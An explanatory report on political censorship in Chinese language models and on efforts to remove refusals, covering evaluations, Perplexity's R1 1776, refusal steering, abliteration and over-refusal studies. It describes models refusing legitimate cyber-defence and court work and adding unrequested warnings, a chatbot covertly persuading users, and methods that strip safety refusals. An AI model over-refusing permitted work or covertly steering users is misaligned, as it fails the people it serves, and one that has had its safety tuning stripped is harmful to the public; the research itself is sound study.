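CAISI found a wider difference that November in a model from Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions. The US government also has a stake in the result, and the Commerce Secretary responded to the DeepSeek evaluation by calling reliance on the company's models "dangerous and shortsighted". But academic studies have found similar differences. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 and o3-mini-high with 1,200 questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and found significant differences between both models and languages.

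When Naseh and colleagues translated their English prompts, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts and found that answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The difference may be because a chatbot's owner can filter answers in every language on its service, while the effect of tuning in the weights may depend more on which languages the training examples used. If so, a person who downloads a Chinese model and uses it in English may encounter less censorship than someone who uses the same company's website.

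Political tuning also affects answers on subjects beyond China's internal politics. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service found DeepSeek fairly neutral about Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991, but more evasive as questions approached the present. In both Chinese and English, the model avoided discussing a Chinese ambassador's 2023 claim that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law.

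Government testing of this kind has not kept up with new releases. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards but includes no test of political narratives.

### Deliberate tuning or censored training text

A Chinese model might repeat the official account because its developer tuned it to, or because censors had already removed other accounts from its training data. Without access to that data, researchers have to infer the cause from how the model behaves.

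Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese, but that the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger than the gap between languages. They reasoned that if Chinese text were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter more than the origin of the model. The Chinese models also refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions, which covered subjects that people can look up on Baidu's censored search engine. That would be surprising if the models were just weaker or more cautious in general. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with images. Chinese models gave the official account 12 percentage points more often than other models on highly sensitive images, but only 3 points more often on milder ones.

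The results of the experiment by Liu and colleagues are even harder to explain by text missing from the training data. A model doesn't need to know about any suppressed event to help with a petition, and the Chinese models were more willing to help when the request concerned another country.

DeepSeek's R1 censors more than its V3, though both share a base model and so learned from the same pre-training text. The extra censorship therefore probably came from something DeepSeek did after pre-training. V3 censored only 13% of the prompts that R1 censored. Some of that difference arises because the researchers picked prompts on which R1 did badly, but China Media Project, using its own questions, also found that complete answers in Chinese fell from 52% with V3 to 30% with R1.

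A few examples can be enough to train a model to censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed, so a buyer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

Training text can also produce a slant without any intention to censor. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, described a *Nature* study that used a version of Llama 2 trained on little or no Chinese state media. After researchers trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. With 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, where the original had described it as an autocracy.

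CEPA, a think tank, reported on an audit of DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine. The answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points. The model's Chinese developer could have done this deliberately, but it seems more likely that the model picked up the talking points from Russian text in its training data.

Researchers therefore have good evidence that tuning causes many of the refusals and stock answers, but they can seldom tell why a fluent answer omits a particular fact. They also cannot prove that regulation led companies to tune their models. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused the least. But its academic origins might explain the difference equally well. Liu and colleagues could not separate refusals that come from a model's weights from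 those that come from a provider's filters, though they saw the different treatment of China in open-weight models too.

### Political terms and insecure code

Political tuning may also affect work unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike tested R1 as a programming assistant and found that it wrote less secure code when a prompt contained terms the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

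CrowdStrike's testers first gave DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models simple programming prompts, then added political details that were irrelevant to the task (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). Mentioning subjects such as Tibet, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs raised the rate of vulnerabilities in R1's code by nearly half, according to Underhill (2025) in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*. The flaws included passwords and other secrets written into the code. R1 also refused to write any code for about half of the politically sensitive prompts, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. A programmer would notice these refusals but would have no reason to connect a security flaw with a political detail in the prompt.

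CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. In a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, the company suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow matter changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. On this account, training meant to make R1 loyal to the party also taught it bad associations with words such as "Uyghur", and these affected its programming. R1's refusals could also explain the result. If it declines half the sensitive prompts, the tasks it accepts may be harder to complete securely. Repeating the experiment on a copy of R1 without its political tuning would help to decide between these explanations.

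### Slant in Western models

The *Nature* researchers could not retrain closed American models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88% of the time. The figure was 84% for GPT-4o, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Claude Sonnet. The models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests that their training data included such material.

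*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a program that distinguishes sanitised Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and found evidence of censorship bias in every model tested. Such bias can arise without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic favouring Beijing, and Osmonbekov points out that the *Nature* study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

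Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to produce political criticism concerning ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about the five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about the five freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused every one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five flyers about Xi, with one response stating that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Two of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests.

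Safety tuning is a plausible cause of these refusals. A model that has learned to avoid illegal activity may apply Thailand's ban on insulting the king to a user in Sydney, where the law protects nobody. Even if that is the cause, the refusals extend the ban to people who do not live under it.

Developers also test their own models for political balance. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own measure of even-handedness. This does not necessarily conflict with the flyers, since a model may treat the American left and right alike but Trump and Xi differently. However, a company that designs the test for its own model also chooses which kinds of imbalance to measure.

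A provider can also steer a model without changing its weights. In May 2025, for example, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. A provider can change these instructions overnight for all users at once, but a person who runs an open-weight model at home can write their own.

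### What political tuning does to users

Grok's interruptions were easy to notice. To test the effect of a subtler system prompt, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot discreetly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

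The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was just detectable on a finer scale that combined three questions, where it was about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to keep using it.

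A determined company might have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues found. They used only a restrained system prompt, and they note that training a model to persuade can make it more effective. But they also chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect even smaller effects in a heated election.

The experiment is good evidence that a politically tuned model won't quietly convert large numbers of people who use it for other things. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of withholding facts. The covert chatbot needed an opening in the conversation, but a question about what happened in Beijing in June 1989 already provides one, and may get a censored answer every time. In that respect the exchange is closer to the open conversation, in which people discussed the subject directly. But the 21-point figure doesn't apply here either, because a refusal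 or an evasive paragraph is not a sustained argument against the user's opinion.

The harm would also differ from what Velez and colleagues measured, which was opinions about a policy. A person who believes that the tanks were on parade has a false belief about an event, even if their opinion of the Chinese government doesn't change. Pan and Xu argue that people who know least are the most exposed. Well-informed users often ask sensitive questions to test a model, while others want to know the answer. This is plausible, but Pan and Xu did not test it. Testing it would mean giving censored and uncensored answers to people who know little about a subject, then checking later what they believed and whether they had looked for information elsewhere.

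Perhaps few conversations raise such subjects. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Questions about Chinese dissidents must be a small part of that 6%. The number of such questions could grow as companies build search tools and assistants on Chinese open-weight models, because their users may not know which model is answering.

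## What removing political tuning achieves

Developers can get a Chinese model to stop refusing questions about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan with little loss of general ability. They have provided much less evidence about whether the new answers are accurate. In at least one large model, researchers removed most political refusals and left safety refusals almost unchanged, but the same method damaged safety tuning in smaller models.

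### Perplexity's account of R1 1776

Perplexity's R1 1776, an altered version of R1 released in February 2025, is the best-documented case. Perplexity wanted to use R1's reasoning in its own products, but said in a blog post quoted by eWeek that it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". It gave the example of asking R1 how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis, including the risk that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

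Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Perplexity then gathered about 40,000 user prompts on those topics in several languages, wrote or collected factual answers with reasoning, and retrained R1 on the prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reported that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the work. Perplexity did not disclose exactly where it got them.

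Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page published with the weights, describes the company's own test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely each model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" reply. They rated none of R1 1776's answers as censored, compared with about 85% of the original R1's, 73% of DeepSeek-V3's, 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, 1% of o3-mini's and none of GPT-4o's.

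Performance in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. The original and altered models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point on three standard tests. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a drop too small to mean much.

Perplexity chose the topics, supplied the answers and designed the test, so its perfect score needs outside confirmation. The test also measured evasion rather than accuracy, so a frank answer about the 1989 killings could have counted as uncensored even if it got the details wrong.

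### What independent tests found

Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's paid service to give R1 1776 the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and found no censored answers. This is good evidence for Perplexity's main claim, since the researchers collected the prompts themselves.

They also tested accuracy by asking two OpenAI models to compare R1 1776's answers to 600 of the prompts with answers obtained from the original R1 with a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. GPT-4.1 also rated the original's answers closer to those of a third OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, about 70% of the time.

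In one of its errors, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither. His activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he only signed the charter.

These comparisons show which answer a judge preferred, but give no error rate for either model. AI judges can also be wrong about little-known dissidents, and Naseh and colleagues were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method. Still, both judges favoured the original R1. If Perplexity's retraining had made R1 more accurate on questions it already answered, the judges should have preferred the retrained model.

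A second problem appeared when people compressed the model. Large models are expensive to run, so users often store each weight with fewer digits, a step called quantisation. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with and without quantisation. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics in English and Chinese, none of which the uncompressed copy refused. The compressed copy gave R1's standard apology when asked to explain Tiananmen Square.

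Perplexity had made the same mistake with its own customers. One of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the paid service was running a compressed version, which censored much more than the version the company had evaluated. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship, possibly because they used the service after the fix or a different size of model.

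Nobody has established why the refusals came back. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, an online discussion of the result, suggests that retraining may have changed each weight by less than the rounding step, in which case rounding would undo many of these changes. Another suggestion is that DeepSeek originally trained R1 at low precision, so compression partly restores the original. That fits the full-size R1 better than the 70-billion-parameter version, which is built on Meta's Llama. Either way, someone who downloads a compressed copy can't rely on tests of the uncompressed model. Perplexity's page for R1 1776 lists twelve compressed versions.

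Chinese official lines have also persisted in models that Western companies say they have retrained. When China Media Project (2025) ran one of these, Bespoke-Stratos-32B, on a local machine and asked about Taiwan, the model repeated typical phrases from Chinese state media. Lingua Sinica, summarising the group's work, reports that "uncensored" versions still produce claims such as that Taiwan has been "part of China since ancient times".

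### Why a free answer can still be inaccurate

A refusal may conceal an accurate answer, and in R1 it often did. Naseh and colleagues used a jailbreak that produced full answers to 97.9% of the prompts that R1 normally censored. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found something similar in the Chinese model GLM-Z1. It answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, so it had evidently learned the facts, but it refused some questions on the same subjects in Chinese.

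Removing refusals adds no facts to a model, so it can answer questions freely and still repeat what it learned from state media. In the *Nature* study, researchers trained a Llama model on Chinese state news. Its slant came from that text, so an engineer looking for refusals to remove might find none.

To test the effect on accuracy, Frank suppressed the internal activity linked to political sensitivity in four small models. Three of them, from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Microsoft, gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers afterwards, and Frank concludes that removing the censorship lets such models simply answer the question. But the gain was small. Human raters marked 15 of 32 answers from these models as accurate before the change and 17 of 32 after it, and evasive answers fell from six to four. These models seldom refused in the first place, and Microsoft's was never subject to Chinese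 rules, so there was little censorship to remove.

The fourth model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began to make things up. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the party. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, another 20% gave the wrong date, and only one was accurate. Some of those answers came from changes strong enough to garble the model's text, which makes the overall results look worse. Frank's explanation is that the model's signal for "politically sensitive" was mixed up with its knowledge of the events, so suppressing the signal damaged the knowledge.

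Removing political tuning can leave users worse off than the censored original did if the altered model makes up answers to questions it used to refuse. A student who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a confident paragraph about the wrong massacre might copy it into an essay.

Counting refusals can also make an alteration look more successful than it is. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of Chinese models' answers to political requests in Chinese were deflections, such as heavily qualified replies or advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. An altered model tested only in English, or only for outright refusals, could pass while still deflecting in Chinese. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. It refused none of them, so removing refusals would change almost nothing, yet an AI judge gave its answers the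 highest possible score for official framing. AI judges in the same study reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did, so the exact score deserves little weight.

### Whether safety tuning can stay

The value of removing political tuning depends partly on whether a developer can remove it without weakening safety tuning. If both depend on the same parts of a model, anyone who gets the model to answer questions about Tiananmen also makes it more willing to help build a bomb.

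Frank looked for this overlap in five models by comparing the internal activity associated with politically sensitive prompts to the activity associated with harmful ones. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, four of the models scored close to 0 throughout their middle and later layers. The fifth, Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, scored 0.93 in its early layers with a narrow set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set, so the overlap may depend on which political subjects are involved.

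Low scores don't guarantee that the two kinds of refusal work independently. Frank tentatively reports that suppressing the safety pattern in Qwen3-8B also weakened political censorship, even though the two patterns were nearly unrelated. A more direct test is to remove political refusals and then send the model harmful requests.

Researchers at Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that compresses AI models, removed political tuning from three of Alibaba's Qwen models (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025, *Refusal Steering*). They adjusted the models' internal activity as they ran, without retraining them. They used 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful prompts that any model should refuse. An AI judge counted official narratives and deflections as refusals, so the refusal figures for the political prompts include more than explicit refusals to answer.

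| Qwen model | Political prompts refused, before and after | Harmful prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion parameters, standard | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The largest model lost most of its political refusals with no measured loss of safety. The smaller standard model went from answering 1 in 100 harmful prompts to answering 45 in 100. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that a large model can represent political and safety refusals separately, while a small one merges them. Size may not be the whole explanation, because Frank found the two patterns nearly unrelated in a Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters.

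The result for the large model was also the best of eight attempts. The other seven left it refusing between 81% and 92% of the harmful prompts, so someone less careful, or less interested in safety, would probably have weakened its refusals. The successful version's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 77% to 68%, although its scores on mathematics and most other tests barely changed.

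Some of the removed refusals may not have been political. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered 30% to 40% a reasonable refusal rate for their political prompts, because some of the prompts could incite insurrection or lead to serious legal trouble. The large model ended up refusing 24%, so it may have answered a few requests that the researchers thought it should decline.

García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the new answers were true. Multiverse has also altered DeepSeek R1 itself, cutting it to less than half its size. The company says GPT-5 judged the altered model's factual answers comparable to those of Western models, according to FeedBagel's *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size*.

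No one seems to have published a measurement of whether R1 1776 became more willing to help with harmful requests. Perplexity reported results for censorship, mathematics and reasoning, but none for safety. The closest evidence comes from Rager and colleagues, who tested a compressed 70-billion-parameter version. It still refused requests about weapons, hacking and fraud. It answered questions on some subjects that DeepSeek's own model of that size refused, including drug use and academic cheating, but so did Meta's unaltered Llama.

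This is weak evidence that safety tuning survived, because compression had already restored the political refusals in that copy and could have restored safety refusals too. The study does not report how often the uncompressed version gave harmful answers.

R1 also had less safety tuning to lose than many models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested the original R1 on a standard set of harmful requests and found that it gave harmful answers to a substantial number, including some about cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. The rate was highest for misinformation, at 58.8%. A high rate in R1 1776 would therefore be little evidence on its own that removing the political tuning had weakened its safety tuning. Testing this would require giving both models the same harmful requests at the same precision, which is possible because the weights of both are public.

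### Who chooses the replacement answers

The best argument for removing political tuning is that it gives people true information and puts nobody in physical danger. R1 1776 shows that a company can remove the tuning without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, and people who prefer DeepSeek's version can still download it. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* calls the work a positive effort to make a model reflect its user's values, and notes that widely used open-weight models give their developers soft power. China Media Project wants companies to do much more. In June 2025 it complained that they were doing "little (if anything)" to retrain DeepSeek's models against official bias.

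The best objection is that someone has to write the new answers. Perplexity decided which 300 topics to correct and which sources to trust, and users can't inspect the 40,000 training examples to see whether it chose well. China censors all the topics, so the retraining was not designed to correct the slants of Western models. On the model's public discussion page, the user lzh7522 argued in *Ethical issue(s)* that retraining on these topics alone had simply produced a model biased towards another political view. In *R1-1776 is a model that exhibits more bias against China*, FICON-Team thought the model was more hostile to China than ChatGPT and doubted that the people who gathered the data had investigated anything there. A blog post, *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), called the bias "rebranded".

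None of these critics tested the model. The results from Naseh and colleagues give them limited support. R1 1776's answers differed more from an American model's than the original R1's did, and the errors about Qin Yongmin all exaggerated his role as an opponent of the government. But one biography can't establish a pattern, and ordinary hallucination would explain the errors equally well. Perplexity's test could not have settled the matter, because it checked whether answers were too soft on China but not whether they were too harsh.

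Despite the objection, Perplexity's tuning isn't equivalent to DeepSeek's. Nobody had to adopt R1 1776, and Perplexity's stated aim was factual accuracy, so a historian who found a false answer would give the company a reason to change it. This defence would be much stronger if Perplexity published the answers with their sources so that historians could check them.

Multiverse's approach partly avoids the problem because it supplies no new answers. García-Ferrero and colleagues say they force no political stance on the model and only let it use what it has already learned. But this leaves any slant from the training text in place. Developers who write replacement answers can correct that slant, but they may add their own.

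The same method can also create political refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues raised the share of questions about world politics that their large model refused from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on other subjects, and to 72% with a modest effect. One question was whether Britain's National Health Service was collapsing. The researchers suggest this could suit a business that wants its assistant to stay out of politics, but a government could also use it to make a model refuse questions about the government's record.

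## The argument that removing refusals restores access to information

Perplexity set out to remove only China's political censorship from R1. Others also remove safety refusals, arguing that adults should be able to ask a model on their own computer anything and that refusals mostly block harmless requests. There is good evidence that refusals have blocked legitimate work in cyber-defence and criminal law. But newer models seldom refuse the harmless requests in older tests, and removing every refusal also makes a model much more willing to help with harmful requests.

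### Ownership and plural values

Eric Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* is still the fullest statement of the case. His argument from ownership is "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Just as a toaster or a knife does what its owner wants, a model running on the owner's machine should answer when the owner asks. This argument is more about control than information, since it would apply even if the answer were worthless.

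Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut the essay and then to defend it, and published both replies in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The rebuttal was that an AI model, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society. The defence was that people can misuse cars too, and the law punishes drivers who break the rules instead of banning driving. The comparison with cars also helps the critics, because the law requires brakes and driving licences as well. Owning a computer is a good reason to let someone read and write what they like on it, but a much weaker reason to ignore the effects on other people.

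Hartford's second argument is that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. The models in question had learned from answers written by ChatGPT, so they had picked up OpenAI's decisions about what to decline. Hartford thought the result reflected American popular culture and a liberal, progressive bias. Hartford argued that a group that wanted to train its own values into a model needed to start from one that didn't already have somebody else's values.

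The essay concedes that OpenAI's tuning is "pretty good" for general purposes, approves of public chatbots that resist dangerous questions, and says that spreading instructions for bombs is not a worthy goal. Hartford later said "I do not oppose alignment" in an interview for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, and explained that alignment should be up to whoever provides a service. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then run the same model with different limits.

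This arrangement works only if a provider adds the limits. A person who runs the altered model at home has no provider, so they get the model without limits. The examples also don't justify removing every refusal. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood disagree about abortion, but neither wants a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. Disagreement about values is a good reason to let people change a model's tuning on contested moral and political questions, but not to remove limits that nearly every group would put back.

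Hartford removed answers that seemed biased along with the refusals. A reader commenting on the essay asked how anyone could identify biased answers, and whether removing them would just give the model a different bias. Perplexity faced the same objection to R1 1776.

### The comparison with a search engine

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular program for removing refusals, made a simpler argument to the American broadcaster NPR in May 2026. Weidmann said that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because models are "tools" (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). In November, Weidmann told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more.

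Comparing a model to a librarian is partly justified. Librarians do not normally ask why a reader wants a book on poisons, and most people would object if they did. If a model only finds what is already in print, its refusals hinder access to material that the same person could get elsewhere.

But a model also does things that search engines traditionally left to the reader. It combines scattered sources, adapts the result to the user's circumstances and answers follow-up questions when something goes wrong. How much this adds to information already online depends on the subject, and researchers have tested how much it adds for weapons. Comparing models to search engines also makes models sound more reliable than they are, because search results show where each page came from, while a model can make up an answer and give no source.

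Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, objected to the scale of distribution. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone without restriction is different. His objection applies even if the model is only a tool, since societies distribute some tools more freely than others.

Weidmann's "That's it" is also a factual claim, that removal changes whether a model answers and nothing else. Tests of altered models contradict it.

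### Who gets a model without refusals

Weidmann also told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what people may ask, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He argued that if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does, the existing power structure will be locked in "forever".

This argument is partly right, because a few companies do write the rules for the leading models. The early draft of the US government's contract clause would also have exempted its agencies from many of those rules, so officials could have got answers that the same company's model would refuse to give the public.

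On this argument, refusals are most troubling when the question is about powerful institutions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models 60 questions that each invited a critical opinion, such as which institution of a certain type most deserved a particular accusation. When asked directly, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 complied 3.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 58.8%, with the rest in between. These rates don't measure how common such refusals are, because Jordan kept only questions that Anthropic's Opus 5 had refused at least once. A developer might also reasonably not want its model to accuse a real hospital or charity without specific evidence. Even so, current models do sometimes decline to help people criticise institutions.

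Removing refusals lets the public use models as freely as governments and large companies do, but it does not make the public as powerful. Governments and large companies can also afford more computing power and get the best closed models, which are months ahead of the best open ones. NPR reported that companies using closed models to find and patch security flaws may keep an advantage over attackers who use open ones. Many of the people who would gain from removing refusals are not in conflict with the powerful. Fraudsters, for example, are more likely to use an uncensored model against pensioners than against a government ministry.

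Some arguments for openness do not support removing refusals. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher then at Mozilla, told 404 Media that open datasets and models at least let outsiders know how they operate, whereas with OpenAI "it's difficult to know". That is a reason to publish weights and data, but researchers can study a model's refusals without distributing a copy that lacks them.

The power argument is more persuasive to people who worry more about control by a few companies than about misuse by many individuals. Andrew Arditi, who helped establish the science behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about altered models.

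### Work that refusals obstruct

The most easily tested argument is that refusals block legitimate work. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counter-terrorism research centre, said police might use such a model to simulate possible attacks. A start-up already sells these models, and heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reported that they help security teams but create new risks of misuse. Hartford gave the example of a novelist who may need a character who tortures and kills. Content moderators have to read threats to classify them, and doctors and historians also work with material that can look dangerous out of context.

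Two studies have measured refusals of legitimate requests in real work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that student teams made to language models while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% of these requests. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. It was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading system logs.

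The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those without them. They also refused more often when students said they were on the defending team or that the competition was authorised (21.8%) than when students gave no such explanation (11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat a claim of permission as a trick, because attackers often make the same claim.

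These figures probably overstate the problem for someone using a current model. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Campbell and colleagues counted vague or generic help as a refusal, and they knew that every request came from a defender, information that isn't available to a model. Llama, the open-weight model, already had the lowest refusal rate, at 6.6%, compared with 19.5% for Claude.

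The second study comes from a court. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use open-weight models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, and models sometimes refuse to process them or add warnings that nobody asked for. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, took 100 severe passages from public rulings and turned them into 5,200 requests in four languages. Five open-weight models gave these results:

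| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Translations with an added warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0% | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 0% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These refusals protect nobody, because the rulings are public, the crimes are in the past, and the clerk already has the text. They are also erratic. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German, and the same request could fail once and succeed the next time. The rates for ordinary court work would be much lower, though, because the researchers chose the most disturbing passages from more than 15,000 rulings, most of which contain nothing sensitive.

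Summaries can also leave out or soften explicit details, a less visible problem that may matter more to a court. An AI judge marked 12.3% of the original Llama's summaries as doing this, compared with 3.7% after the researchers removed the model's refusals. Those figures come from a single judge, and AI judges often disagreed on this measure, but a manual check also found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial facts about an offence. A clerk who relied on such a summary would have no warning that anything was missing.

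### What over-refusal tests measure

General tests of over-refusal give a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count how many it declines. XSTest, an early example, has 250 prompts written by hand, while OR-Bench has more than 80,000 generated automatically. Wuhrmann and colleagues describe XSTest as largely solved by current models. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated", meaning that the models now refuse so few of the prompts that their scores hardly differ.

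Llama 3.3 refused 3.6% of XSTest's prompts, which weakens the complaint that current models constantly refuse innocent questions. The complaint may still hold for specialists, whose requests look much more like harmful ones than a question about killing a computer program does. The same model refused about twice as large a share of the court's summaries.

A low refusal rate is also not enough to make a model good, since a model that helped everyone with everything would score perfectly. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 prompts from biological research, therefore includes 15 further requests with no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. A well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of these. An uncensored model would do very well on the 141 research prompts but fail on the 15 further requests.

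The requests that models still refuse tend to be for something the user could use directly, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan rewrote 265 of these as requests for an explanation of the same subject, and the models answered 263 of them every time. None of the 265 came from the collections of clearly harmful prompts. On this evidence, current models withhold working material far more often than they refuse to explain a subject. Their refusals therefore keep little from a curious reader, though they may still be a serious obstacle for a security engineer who needs a working script.

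### A base-rate example

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a model refuses can be harmless, even if the model is accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the 5,090 refused requests would be harmful.

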